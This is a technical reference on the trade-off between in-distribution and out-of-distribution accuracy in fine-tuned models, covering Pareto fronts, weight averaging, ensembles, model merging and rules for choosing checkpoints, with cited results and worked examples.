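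The learning-rate schedule can also bias a comparison between methods. In Joshi and colleagues' reruns, SFT used a cosine schedule and RL used a constant rate. They compared finished models, which avoids the problem. If they had compared checkpoints from halfway through training, the SFT models would not yet have gone through the small steps at the end of their schedule, a phase that the RL schedule doesn't have.

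### The area under the front

Two fronts often cross, and then neither method is better everywhere. Some researchers reduce each front to one number, the area beneath it. For front points with ID accuracies x₁ < x₂ < ... and OOD accuracies y₁, y₂, ..., a common version is:

area = x₁y₁ + (x₂ − x₁)y₂ + (x₃ − x₂)y₃ + ...

The area under the front is the share of the plot that the front dominates, if accuracies run from 0 to 1. Suppose method A produces one model, at (0.7, 0.6), and method B produces two, at (0.5, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.5). A's area is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and B's is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50, so B scores higher. But only A has a model that reaches 60% on both tests. If a user doesn't care about accuracies below 50% and measures the area from (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0), A's area is 0.02 and B's is zero.

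The area therefore depends on where the measurement starts. A wide spread of models also increases it, even if nobody would use the models at the ends. Like the front itself, the area can grow but not shrink as more runs and checkpoints are added.

Li and colleagues used this summary with different axes, ordinary accuracy and adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered very slightly to cause mistakes. They tested classifiers as often as every 50 steps early in training. On one dataset, Caltech256, robustness rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90%.

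| Method | CIFAR-10 | Caltech256 | CUB-200 (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

BitFit, which trains only the constants added inside each layer, has by far the largest area on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues conclude that Compacter, which adds small trainable modules inside the network, is better for harder datasets, but its lead over BitFit on Caltech256 and CUB-200 is only 0.01, and the table of areas has no error ranges. The big differences are between these two methods and the two in the bottom rows of the table.

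The ranking of methods changes when the vertical axis measures something different. When Li and colleagues tested classifiers on image styles absent from the fine-tuning data, they found no trade-off between accuracy on those styles and ordinary accuracy. Full fine-tuning had the highest OOD accuracy, about 73%, despite its small area in the robustness comparison. Linear probing had the lowest, about 61%. By contrast, linear probing beat full fine-tuning on OOD data on average in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

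### Rankings depend on the pretraining data

A method that does well with one base model can do badly with another. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers of the same type that had been pretrained on different collections of images. ImageNet-1K has just over a million images, ImageNet-21K about 14 million and LAION-2B two billion. The table gives the average change in OOD accuracy, in percentage points, after fine-tuning separately on each of eight datasets.

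| Method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Model soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |

The model soup averages the weights of the pretrained model and three fine-tuned versions of it. It is the best of the four after pretraining on either ImageNet collection, but much worse than linear probing or LoRA after pretraining on LAION-2B. A researcher who switched the pretraining data from ImageNet to LAION-2B would therefore recommend linear probing instead of the soup.

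These figures cover only one axis. Linear probing tends to score lower on the fine-tuning task, so on a plot of both accuracies it could be on the Pareto front alongside methods that learn more and forget more.

The LAION-2B column also depends on the settings. The gentler settings cut full fine-tuning's loss to 4.8 pp, which puts it well ahead of the soup made with the standard settings. A soup of models trained with the gentler settings might do better too, so the ranking could change again once each method has its own best settings.

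## Is the front the best that can be achieved?

The front of a checkpoint plot is usually not the best that can be achieved. It shows the best of the models that researchers trained, saved and tested, and better models may be possible.

| Boundary | Models it covers | How researchers learn where it is |
|---|---|---|
| The plotted front | The checkpoints in the plot | They observe it, apart from test error |
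| One method's best | Everything the method could produce with any settings | They estimate it by trying more settings |
| The best of all known methods | Everything any known method could produce | They estimate it by trying more methods |
| The edge of the attainable set | Every possible model | They can calculate it only for simple artificial problems |

Each boundary covers all the models in the row above it and more, so it lies in the same place or further up and to the right.

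Models can do better than the plotted front on Camelyon17, a tissue-image dataset. Teney and colleagues plotted thousands of classifiers, but they note that published results on this dataset exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their plot. A model that exceeds both dominates every plotted point. The published methods used knowledge about the task beyond what ordinary training supplies. The falling pattern Teney and colleagues found was real, but it described one type of network trained in a few ways.

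A thorough search over one method's settings doesn't show what other methods can do. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* calls the trade-off between learning and forgetting fundamental, because more and larger updates teach a model more but also change more of what it already knew. Its experiments varied the main settings of full fine-tuning, LoRA and a new method that updates only selected entries in a memory built into the model. The new method learned more and forgot less than the other two, so their fronts were not a fundamental limit, though one may exist.

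### Beating a point with a coin toss

Two saved models can sometimes beat a third without any new training. Suppose model A scores (60, 70), B scores (70, 60) and C scores (80, 58), with ID accuracy first. All three are on the front. Now send each input to A with probability t and otherwise to C, ignoring what the input contains. The chance of a correct answer to any input is t times A's chance plus (1 − t) times C's. Averaged over each test, this gives:

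expected ID accuracy = 60t + 80(1 − t) = 80 − 20t

expected OOD accuracy = 70t + 58(1 − t) = 58 + 12t

An even coin toss (t = 1/2) gives (70, 64), which matches B's ID accuracy and beats its OOD accuracy by 4 percentage points. Setting t = 1/3 gives about (73, 62), which is better than B on both axes. Any t from 1/6 to 1/2 dominates B.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the expected accuracies trace the straight line from C to A. If random mixtures count as models, a front with a point below the line between two others cannot be the edge of the attainable set. But a mixture requires storing both models and may give different answers to the same question on different days.

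A system that recognises unfamiliar inputs could do better than tossing a coin to choose between A and C. Suppose it sends a share d of the ID inputs to C and the same share of the OOD inputs to A, and its routing mistakes are unrelated to how hard the questions are. With d = 0.5 it only matches the coin toss, with d = 0.75 it scores (75, 67), and with perfect recognition it scores (80, 70). Perfect recognition is impossible if identical inputs occur in both datasets, which is also the condition that can make a trade-off unavoidable.

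### Averaging the weights of two models

It is also possible to combine two models into one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced a method called WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × base weights + α × fine-tuned weights

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and setting α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between trace a curve on the plot from the base model's point to the fine-tuned model's. Each new value of α requires another test but no more training.

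The main experiment used a large version of CLIP, which can classify a photograph without fine-tuning by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". The team fine-tuned it on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted collections, including sketches and everyday objects in unusual settings. The table's random mixture is calculated from the accuracies of the first two models.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on the shifted sets (%) |
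|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Random mixture, half of each | 81.4 | 71.0 |
| Averaged weights, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model dominates both of the models it came from, and it also did better than stopping the fine-tuning early. In tests with a smaller CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues could not match the best part of the averaging curve by varying any ordinary hyperparameter. Only a running average of the weights, kept during training, reached the same front.

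The curve can lie above the trajectory because the two follow different paths through the possible weights. Both start at the base model and end at the fine-tuned one, but training follows a winding path as it reduces the error on the fine-tuning data, while the curve follows the straight line between the endpoints, through models that the run never produced.

In the simplest case, fine-tuning changes only the last layer, so averaging the two models' weights gives exactly the average of their scores. Suppose a positive score means "cow". For a cow on a pasture, the base model gives −0.5 and the fine-tuned model gives 3. For a cow on a beach, they give 2 and −1. Each model gets one photograph wrong, but the averages are 1.25 and 0.5, so the combined model gets both right. This works because each model is more confident where it is right. Wortsman and colleagues found a similar pattern, with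 the fine-tuned model more confident on ImageNet and the base model more confident on the shifted images.

When all the layers have changed, there is no such simple explanation. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights typically gives accuracy no better than guessing. But a base model and its fine-tuned version share most of their training, and accuracy usually stays high along the straight line between their weights. Why this happens is an open question, though one conjecture is that the average lies nearer the centre of a region of good solutions.

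More recent work has found gains in other settings. In one run of the bird experiment, Onda and colleagues averaged the base model equally with a model fine-tuned on names. The averaged model was more accurate than the fine-tuned one, both at naming the training birds (91.5% against 91.1%) and on birds absent from training (82.3% against 71.6%). They used only one seed.

A different training method can beat the averaging curve too. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) trained models to find videos by what happens in them and when. Its full method mostly beat the averaging curve of an ordinarily trained model at equal general retrieval accuracy. The paper attributes this gain to a new term in the training loss. Another term, meant to protect general retrieval, only brought the model to a point that averaging could also reach.

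### Combining the answers of two models

An ensemble keeps two models and averages their predictions. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model with a robust one, trained in a way that helps on shifted data but usually lowers ID accuracy somewhat. For several datasets, only the last layer of the robust model was trained.

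They first calibrated both models on ID data by rescaling each model's scores until its average confidence matched its accuracy, then averaged the two models' probabilities. Without calibration, an overconfident standard model could outweigh the robust one in the average even where its prediction was wrong.

| Model | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
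| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

These averages cover 11 natural shifts, such as photographs from new places. On three other datasets, where a cue pointed to the wrong answer in the OOD test, the ensemble's OOD accuracy averaged about 75%, between the standard model's 61% and the robust model's 83%. The standard model can be confidently wrong when the cue is reversed, whereas a missing cue leaves it with low confidence, so the robust model determines the ensemble's prediction.

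Choosing the ensemble's weights by ID accuracy gave an average OOD accuracy of 72.1% across all 14 datasets, compared with 74.7% for the calibrated version. An ensemble needs about twice as much computation per answer as one model.

In *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift*, Dong, Zhao and Lu (2026) train a small model on the outputs and internal features of several existing models. It matched or beat the best single model on the shifted data. However, it needs labelled examples from that data, so the shifted test no longer measures accuracy on unfamiliar material. The guarantee that it does no worse than any of the existing models applies only to its training examples.

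### Mixed results in language models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged the weights of base language models with those of versions trained to follow instructions. Their main method follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The table gives results for Gemma-3 12B on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning. The last column is calculated from the two original models.

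| Share of the instruction-trained model | IFEval (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | MMLU-Pro of a random mixture with the same IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 19.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 41.1 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 39.9 |
| 1 | 77.1 | 39.8 | 39.8 |

Averaging raised the front above the random-mixture line but did not remove the trade-off. The half-and-half model scores higher than both originals on MMLU-Pro but almost 30 points lower than the instruction-trained model on instruction following.

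Weight averaging did much worse on ToxiGen, a safety test where a higher score means less toxic output. The instruction-trained Gemma scored 86.4 and the base model 43.2. A random mixture that used the instruction-trained model 90% of the time would average 82.1, but averaging the weights in that proportion gave only 58.2. Unlike a random mixture, averaged weights are not guaranteed to reach the straight line between the two models. All nine of Hu and colleagues' Qwen merges scored slightly below their base model on this test, at 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3, although they write that no merged model is less safe than its base model.

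In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested whether averaging a model's weights with those of an earlier version reduces forgetting. They measured forgetting by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards, with a correction for guessing. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, mixing in even a little of the earlier model made performance worse, severely so for OpenThinker3-7B. A third model, OpenThinker-7B, improved slightly overall. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights had moved too far apart during training for averaging to work.

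Averaging can also help but still be far from the best option. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) compared methods of fine-tuning Llama3-8B on RTE, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. General accuracy is the average score on four tests covering Chinese exams, school mathematics, general knowledge and coding.

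| Method | RTE accuracy (%) | General accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.0 | 14.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 88.9 | 43.3 |
| V-SoftMask | 88.6 | 56.4 |
| CoFiTune | 88.2 | 61.8 |
| LoRA | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| The paper's pruning method | 89.7 | 62.4 |

The pruning method, in the last row, dominates the other five. Without it, all five would be on the front, and the plot would seem to show that gaining the last few points of RTE accuracy means losing most of the model's general ability. With Qwen2-7B, the pruning method again had the highest RTE accuracy, but CoFiTune kept slightly more general accuracy, 75.2% against 75.1%.

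Full fine-tuning reduced the model's coding score to zero here, which may be a sign of poorly chosen settings. Gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in some earlier comparisons of SFT and RL, so they might have improved this front too.

### Changing the data or the earlier training

Better data can improve both accuracies, as Ren and colleagues' higher-quality mathematics solutions did for Qwen3-14B in mathematics and coding. Replaying earlier data during fine-tuning can also improve both. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang that replay can help a model learn more from limited new-task data. Their own experiments concern out-of-distribution accuracy. They had models generate the replay text themselves, then penalised changes in the models' word probabilities on that text during fine-tuning. When they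 trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, this method almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge tests.

Replay that penalised changes in the probabilities worked just as well on text from another model's pretraining data. But ordinary next-word training on that text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn an unfamiliar source as well as the new task.

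Choices made before fine-tuning can move the front too. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models at different learning rates until all had the same loss on English text, then fine-tuned them until all had the same loss on Spanish. The models pretrained at higher rates forgot less English. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends adding specialist data as early in pretraining as possible, and argues that people who rely on fine-tuning alone need a larger model to do equally well in the specialist field. A plot that starts from one base model leaves out these options.

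### When many methods stop at the same boundary

When many well-tuned methods reach the same boundary and none gets past it, their shared failure is some evidence of a limit. Suppose better models are possible and each of ten methods has an independent 20% chance of finding one. All ten would then fail only about 11% of the time. But if the methods are similar enough to succeed or fail together, the chance that all ten fail is 80%, and the shared boundary is very weak evidence of a limit.

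Some agreement between methods is of this weaker kind. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) found that established ways of merging language models, which all combine the weights of the same original models, generally fall along a similar front between accuracy and length of reasoning. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found substantial losses with every technique it tried for merging several fine-tuned models at once, and concluded that the limits are inherent in merging at scale. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) also warned that merging isn't always reliable. Even a firm limit on merging wouldn't apply to a single model trained on all the tasks together.

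Even a front drawn from more varied methods can fall short of the best achievable, as happened with ImageNet. Taori and colleagues found no training technique that gave consistent, substantial gains in effective robustness across natural shifts. According to Wortsman and colleagues, CLIP without fine-tuning was the first model to achieve such gains. CLIP had learned from images and captions on the web, so the apparently general boundary was partly a limit of training on ImageNet.

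Stronger evidence that the front is a real limit would come from a proof that the two tests require different answers to indistinguishable inputs, or from experiments that train directly for both goals. If models trained on both kinds of data, in many proportions, can't get past the front, then forgetting during fine-tuning isn't the explanation. Researchers should also change the suspected cause of the limit and check whether the front moves as predicted.

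Marek and colleagues did much of this for model size. They trained a small language model on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. They then fine-tuned two 6-million-parameter models on Spanish, with replay to protect their English. The model pretrained on 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

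Their explanation is that the second model was nearly full. Language models typically store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so 6 million parameters hold only 1.5 to 3 megabytes. In further tests, larger models with the same pretraining loss forgot less, as this explanation predicts. The limit therefore depends on model size, and a larger model can get past it. All but one of the experiments used small models, most with no more than 46 million parameters, and the team inferred capacity from size and loss instead of measuring the stored information directly.

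## Which checkpoint should be chosen?

A team that has finished training usually has to pick one of its saved checkpoints, even if better models are possible. The Pareto front rules out the dominated checkpoints, but choosing among the rest depends on how much ID and OOD accuracy matter to the model's users. The choice also depends on which questions the team uses to compare checkpoints, because the highest score is often partly due to luck.

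### Weighting the two accuracies

Suppose a share q of the model's future inputs will be shifted, and the OOD test represents those inputs well. Then:

expected accuracy = (1 − q) × ID accuracy + q × OOD accuracy

The front of the invented run from the start of this reference consists of checkpoint 1 at (55, 64), checkpoint 3 at (72, 63) and checkpoint 4 at (75, 57). If a fraction q of the inputs is shifted, their expected accuracies are 55 + 9q, 72 − 9q and 75 − 18q. Checkpoint 4 is best until q reaches 1/3, where it ties with checkpoint 3 at 69%. Checkpoint 3 is then best until about 94% of the inputs are shifted, and checkpoint 1 is best beyond that.

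If the team is unsure about q, it can use its average estimate, because expected accuracy is linear in q. Joshi and colleagues chose by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities, which is equivalent to setting q to 1/2.

Some errors are more harmful than others. If only 10% of inputs are shifted but an error on one of them does five times as much harm, the weights are 0.9 for ID accuracy and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for OOD accuracy. OOD accuracy then has 0.5/1.4, or 36%, of the total weight, which is just enough to make checkpoint 3 the better choice.

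### Points that no weighting selects

A weighted sum can never select some points on the front. Take the three models from the coin-toss example, A (60, 70), B (70, 60) and C (80, 58). Their expected accuracies are:

A: 60 + 10q

B: 70 − 10q

C: 80 − 22q

B beats A only if q is below 1/2, and it beats C only if q is above 5/6. q can't be both, so B never has the highest score.

B never has the highest expected accuracy because it lies below the straight line from A to C. For any q, points with the same expected accuracy form a straight line on the plot. Expected accuracy rises as this line moves up and to the right, so the best checkpoint is the last one it touches. The line always reaches A or C after it has passed B.

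If only average accuracy matters, missing B is no loss. But B could be the right choice for other reasons. For example, if the team needs at least 65% ID accuracy and at least 60% OOD accuracy, B is the only one of the three checkpoints that qualifies.

### Floors and knees

A floor is a minimum accuracy on one axis. The team discards every checkpoint below it and picks the best of the rest on the other axis. This method can select any point on the front, including one in a dent. For example, if the floor equals B's ID accuracy, B has the highest OOD accuracy of the remaining checkpoints, because any checkpoint with at least B's ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy would dominate B.

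A floor makes sense when a model is useless or unsafe below some level of accuracy. Otherwise it can force a poor trade-off. With a floor of 73% ID accuracy, the team in the invented run would reject checkpoint 3 for falling 1 percentage point short and keep checkpoint 4, whose OOD accuracy is 6 points lower. Because measured accuracy varies with the test sample, a checkpoint whose true accuracy is exactly at the floor will pass only about half the time.

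People also look for a "knee", the point where the front bends most sharply. A common way to find it is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the front and take the point furthest above it. In the invented run, this gives checkpoint 3.

Choosing the point furthest above the line implies a preference between ID and OOD accuracy, set by the line's slope. If the line falls by s points of OOD accuracy for each point of ID accuracy gained, the chosen point has the highest s × ID accuracy + OOD accuracy. This is equivalent to a weighted sum with weight q = 1/(1 + s) on OOD accuracy and 1 − q on ID accuracy. In the invented run, the line falls 7 points of OOD accuracy over 20 points of ID accuracy, so s = 0.35 and q = 0.74.

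Suppose further training produces a very specialised checkpoint at (78, 10). It becomes the new right-hand end of the front, s rises to 2.35, and q falls to 0.30. The knee moves from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4, although neither has changed and nobody would use the specialised checkpoint.

### An endpoint can be useless

Barring ties, the best checkpoint on one axis is always on the front, but it may be useless. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example in which the axes are accuracy and calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy).

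Image classifiers were trained on three kinds of picture, such as clip art and product photographs, and tested on a fourth. Each run had 51 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 5,000. Checkpoints were selected using only held-out pictures of the three training kinds. The table gives the average accuracy on the fourth kind over 180 runs per collection.

| Selection rule | OfficeHome (%) | PACS (%) | TerraIncognita (%) |
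|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 60.87 | 80.73 | 42.74 |
| Lowest calibration error | 2.55 | 73.58 | 41.41 |
| Lowest class-wise calibration error | 1.91 | 52.22 | 28.24 |
| Lowest loss | 60.40 | 80.02 | 42.78 |

On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, step 0 had the lowest calibration error in 94.4% of runs and the lowest class-wise error in 95.6%. At step 0 the classifier hasn't been trained on the task, so it is roughly guessing. It is right about 1 time in 65 and gives each answer a probability of about 1 in 65, so its confidence matches its accuracy almost perfectly.

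Liu and colleagues propose a rule that combines a floor with a second measure:

1. Find the checkpoint with the highest ID validation accuracy.
2. Keep every checkpoint within 0.5 percentage points of it.
3. For these checkpoints, rescale the loss and the class-wise calibration error so that each runs from 0 to 1.
4. Choose the checkpoint whose larger rescaled value is lowest.

They developed the rule on PACS and tested it on 360 runs with the other two collections. Compared with choosing by ID accuracy alone, it lowered calibration error (multiplied by 100) from 2.77 to 2.48 on OfficeHome and from 9.10 to 8.90 on TerraIncognita. Average OOD accuracy rose by 0.21 pp, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so it may not have changed.

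The floor protects only ID accuracy. Across all 540 runs, including those on PACS, the rule lowered OOD accuracy in 118, by at least 1 pp in 76 of them. Using both measures in steps 3 and 4 was not clearly better than using either one alone. In a separate set of OfficeHome runs, the rule gave 61.0% OOD accuracy. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints gave 62.6% when the team recomputed the network's internal normalisation statistics afterwards, and 48.4% when it did not.

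### Where the validation data come from

To choose a checkpoint, a team needs a validation set separate from both the training data and the final test data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing a model is itself a learning problem, so it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. The paper describes three of the four options below. Ye and colleagues used the other, which takes validation data from a different shifted source.

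| Validation data | What the team assumes |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training sources | The test data are similar to the training data |
| Each training source, left out of training in turn | The test source belongs to the same family as the training sources |
| A shifted source that differs from both training and test | Models that do well on this shift also do well on the test's shift |
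| The test source itself | Labelled examples from it are available before the choice |

*HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, reports that most studies in its field validate on held-out examples from the training sources. These examples are easy to get, but they may not distinguish between checkpoints that behave very differently on shifted data. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022), several network designs all reached 100% ID accuracy on one task, but their OOD accuracies ranged from 69% to 88%. More ID data of that kind could not have shown which design was better on OOD data.

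Small differences in ID accuracy can be just as uninformative. Among checkpoints within 0.5 pp of the best in a run, Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between ID and OOD accuracy rankings, with average rank correlations of −0.05, 0.14 and 0.07 on the three collections.

No rule based only on the training sources can always find the best checkpoint for an unknown target. Suppose two checkpoints give different answers to some input. In one possible target domain, every example is that input and the first checkpoint's answer is correct. Another is identical except that the second checkpoint's answer is correct. The training sources are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only them can't choose correctly in both. This proof allows any target, however, and ID data can still be a useful guide when the shift is limited.

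Evidence is mixed on whether shifted validation data work better. According to *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, choosing on an OOD validation set gave OOD accuracy at least as good as choosing on an ID one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite on other datasets, though *WILDS* notes that the procedures differed. Holding out a training source for validation also leaves less data for training, and Ye and colleagues point out that with only two sources, each model would train on just one.

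The similarity between the validation shift and the eventual shift probably matters more than whether the validation data counts as OOD. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) used validation data in which the strength of a misleading cue was between its strengths in the training and test data. For example, a cue that is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test might be right 50% of the time in validation. Building such a validation set requires knowing which cue will change and in which direction.

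### Choosing by loss

Loss and perplexity take little compute to measure because the model doesn't have to generate answers. Choosing by either one often gives an earlier checkpoint than choosing by accuracy. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on worked solutions to maths problems for 10 epochs. Perplexity on the test solutions fell and then rose steeply, while accuracy stayed high.

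They call this over-memorisation. A maths problem can have many valid solutions, but the test includes only one. A model that has memorised particular ways of solving problems may give that solution a very low probability and still reach the right answer in another way.

The team compared rules for selecting checkpoints with LoRA and its variant PiSSA. The ID column averages scores on two maths tests similar to the training data, and the OOD column averages scores on other maths tests.

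| Method | Selection rule | Epoch chosen | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Highest validation accuracy | 9 | 53.00 | 67.88 |
| LoRA | Lowest validation perplexity | 2 | 51.70 | 70.56 |
| LoRA | Highest OOD test accuracy | 1 | 51.25 | 71.32 |
| PiSSA | Highest validation accuracy | 10 | 51.40 | 65.52 |
| PiSSA | Lowest validation perplexity | 2 | 48.45 | 65.46 |
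| PiSSA | Highest OOD test accuracy | 1 | 48.55 | 68.04 |

Which of the three LoRA checkpoints is best depends on what share of future inputs resemble the OOD tests. Epoch 9 is best if less than 33% do, and epoch 1 is best if more than 37% do. The checkpoint with the lowest perplexity is best only between those two values. With PiSSA, both of the other checkpoints dominate the one with the lowest perplexity.

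These differences are small, and the OOD figures for epoch 1 may be slightly too high, because the choices based on OOD test accuracy used the same questions as the accuracies in the table. Ruan and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity is within some range, which is another floor rule. In a related experiment, a model made by averaging the weights from epochs 3 and 10 had higher ID accuracy than either checkpoint, and its average OOD accuracy was 1.2 points higher than epoch 3's and 3.3 points higher than epoch 10's.

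Loss can also be a misleading guide to task accuracy. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images by using search tools. Among their methods for shortening the training transcripts, L1 removes dead-end steps, while L2a and L3a also merge parallel steps and reword the result. For all three, loss on held-out transcripts was lowest at training step 600 and then rose. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

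| Step | L1 (%) | L2a (%) | L3a (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 47.91 | 47.73 | 46.57 |
| 600 | 50.04 | 47.68 | 46.90 |
| 800 | 46.45 | 47.89 | 47.22 |
| 1,396 (last) | 45.11 | 48.10 | 47.55 |

L2a and L3a scored highest at the last step, but only 0.42 and 0.65 pp above step 600. The benchmarks have 1,101 questions in total, so each average has a standard error of about 1.4 pp, and these gains could easily be noise. L1's accuracy fell by 4.9 pp after step 600, which is less likely to be chance, and its lowest loss coincided with its highest accuracy. The experiment shows that similar loss curves can accompany different accuracy curves, but it is weak evidence that choosing by loss would have lowered accuracy for L2a or L3a.

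### The winner's inflated score

Suppose a team tests 20 equally good checkpoints on the same kind of questions and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the true accuracy plus some error, so the selected checkpoint will usually be one whose error was large and positive. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, its score will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, compared with 1.54 for ten checkpoints and 0.56 for two.

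With 500 questions and an accuracy near 70%, one standard error is about 2 pp, so the best of 20 would look almost 4 pp better than it is. In practice the excess is smaller because checkpoints tested on the same questions share much of their error. If ρ is the correlation between the checkpoints' errors, then:

expected excess = 1.87 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

This gives about 2.7 pp for ρ = 0.5 and 1.7 pp for ρ = 0.8. The excess also shrinks if some checkpoints are clearly worse than others, because the worse ones are unlikely to be selected by chance.

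The agent study has this problem because Chen and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint on the same four benchmarks they report. They scored four checkpoints for L1 but only one for ordinary fine-tuning, and they report a 1.7 pp lead for L1. The best of four equally good checkpoints would look about 1.5 pp too good if the errors were independent, or 1.0 pp if ρ were 0.5. Choosing the best of four could therefore account for much of L1's lead.

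### When an OOD test is used for selection

Choosing a checkpoint by its score on an OOD test also inflates that score. The team can fix this by choosing on one half of the questions and reporting accuracy on the other. But both halves come from the same shifted source, so the team has still used knowledge of that shift to make its choice. The score on the second half is a fair estimate for new data from that source, but not for a source the team has never seen.

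*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes a problem with how researchers selected models for VQA-CP, a test of answering questions about pictures. VQA-CP rearranges an existing dataset so that common answers in training are rare in the test. If "yes" is the usual answer to some kind of question in training, "no" is usually right in the test. The dataset had no official validation set, so almost all researchers chose their models on the OOD test. That favoured models that simply reversed the training pattern. On some types of question, random answers drawn from the reversed pattern beat the best published methods.

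The paper argues that the risk is greater for OOD tests than for ordinary ones, because the settings that suit the test may be very different from those that suit the training data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* cites a finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz about Colored MNIST, a set of digits with misleading colours. Most of the gains from specialised training methods disappeared when researchers stopped using data from the test source to choose models.

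Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still report results for models selected on the test source, but they label them as such and don't consider them valid for comparing methods. They also allow only 20 queries per method and test only the final checkpoint of each run, which rules out picking the best checkpoint within a run. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test sources at once, because it is harder to find a model that happens to suit all of them.

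### Does selection beat keeping the last checkpoint?

Chang and colleagues measured how much of the apparent gain from choosing a checkpoint holds on new questions. They used 1,038 checkpoints from 75 SFT runs in 24 set-ups. On the full test sets, the best checkpoint in a run was on average 0.97 percentage points more accurate than the last one. To find out how much of this gain was luck, they used the split-half comparison described earlier, averaging over 200 random splits per run.

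The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 percentage points (95% interval 0.92 to 1.80) on the half of the items used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points (−0.22 to +0.34) on the other half. The paper calls the difference between these two leads same-item optimism.

They also tried choosing checkpoints on separate validation data. One rule, which didn't need the correct answers, picked the checkpoint that most often gave the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints. The table shows how the chosen checkpoints' test accuracy differs from the last checkpoint's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

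| Selection rule | 60 maths runs | 12 commonsense runs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest validation accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

The commonsense runs were a new experiment, and the team fixed the plan for it before training. In both experiments, choosing by loss was worse than keeping the last checkpoint, and neither of the other rules was clearly better than keeping it. Choosing by validation accuracy picked better checkpoints when there was more validation data. Their accuracy rose by 0.32 pp in the maths runs when the validation set grew from 32 examples to just over 300, and by 0.87 pp in the commonsense runs when it grew from 32 to 1,024. But most of that improvement came from avoiding checkpoints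 worse than the last one.

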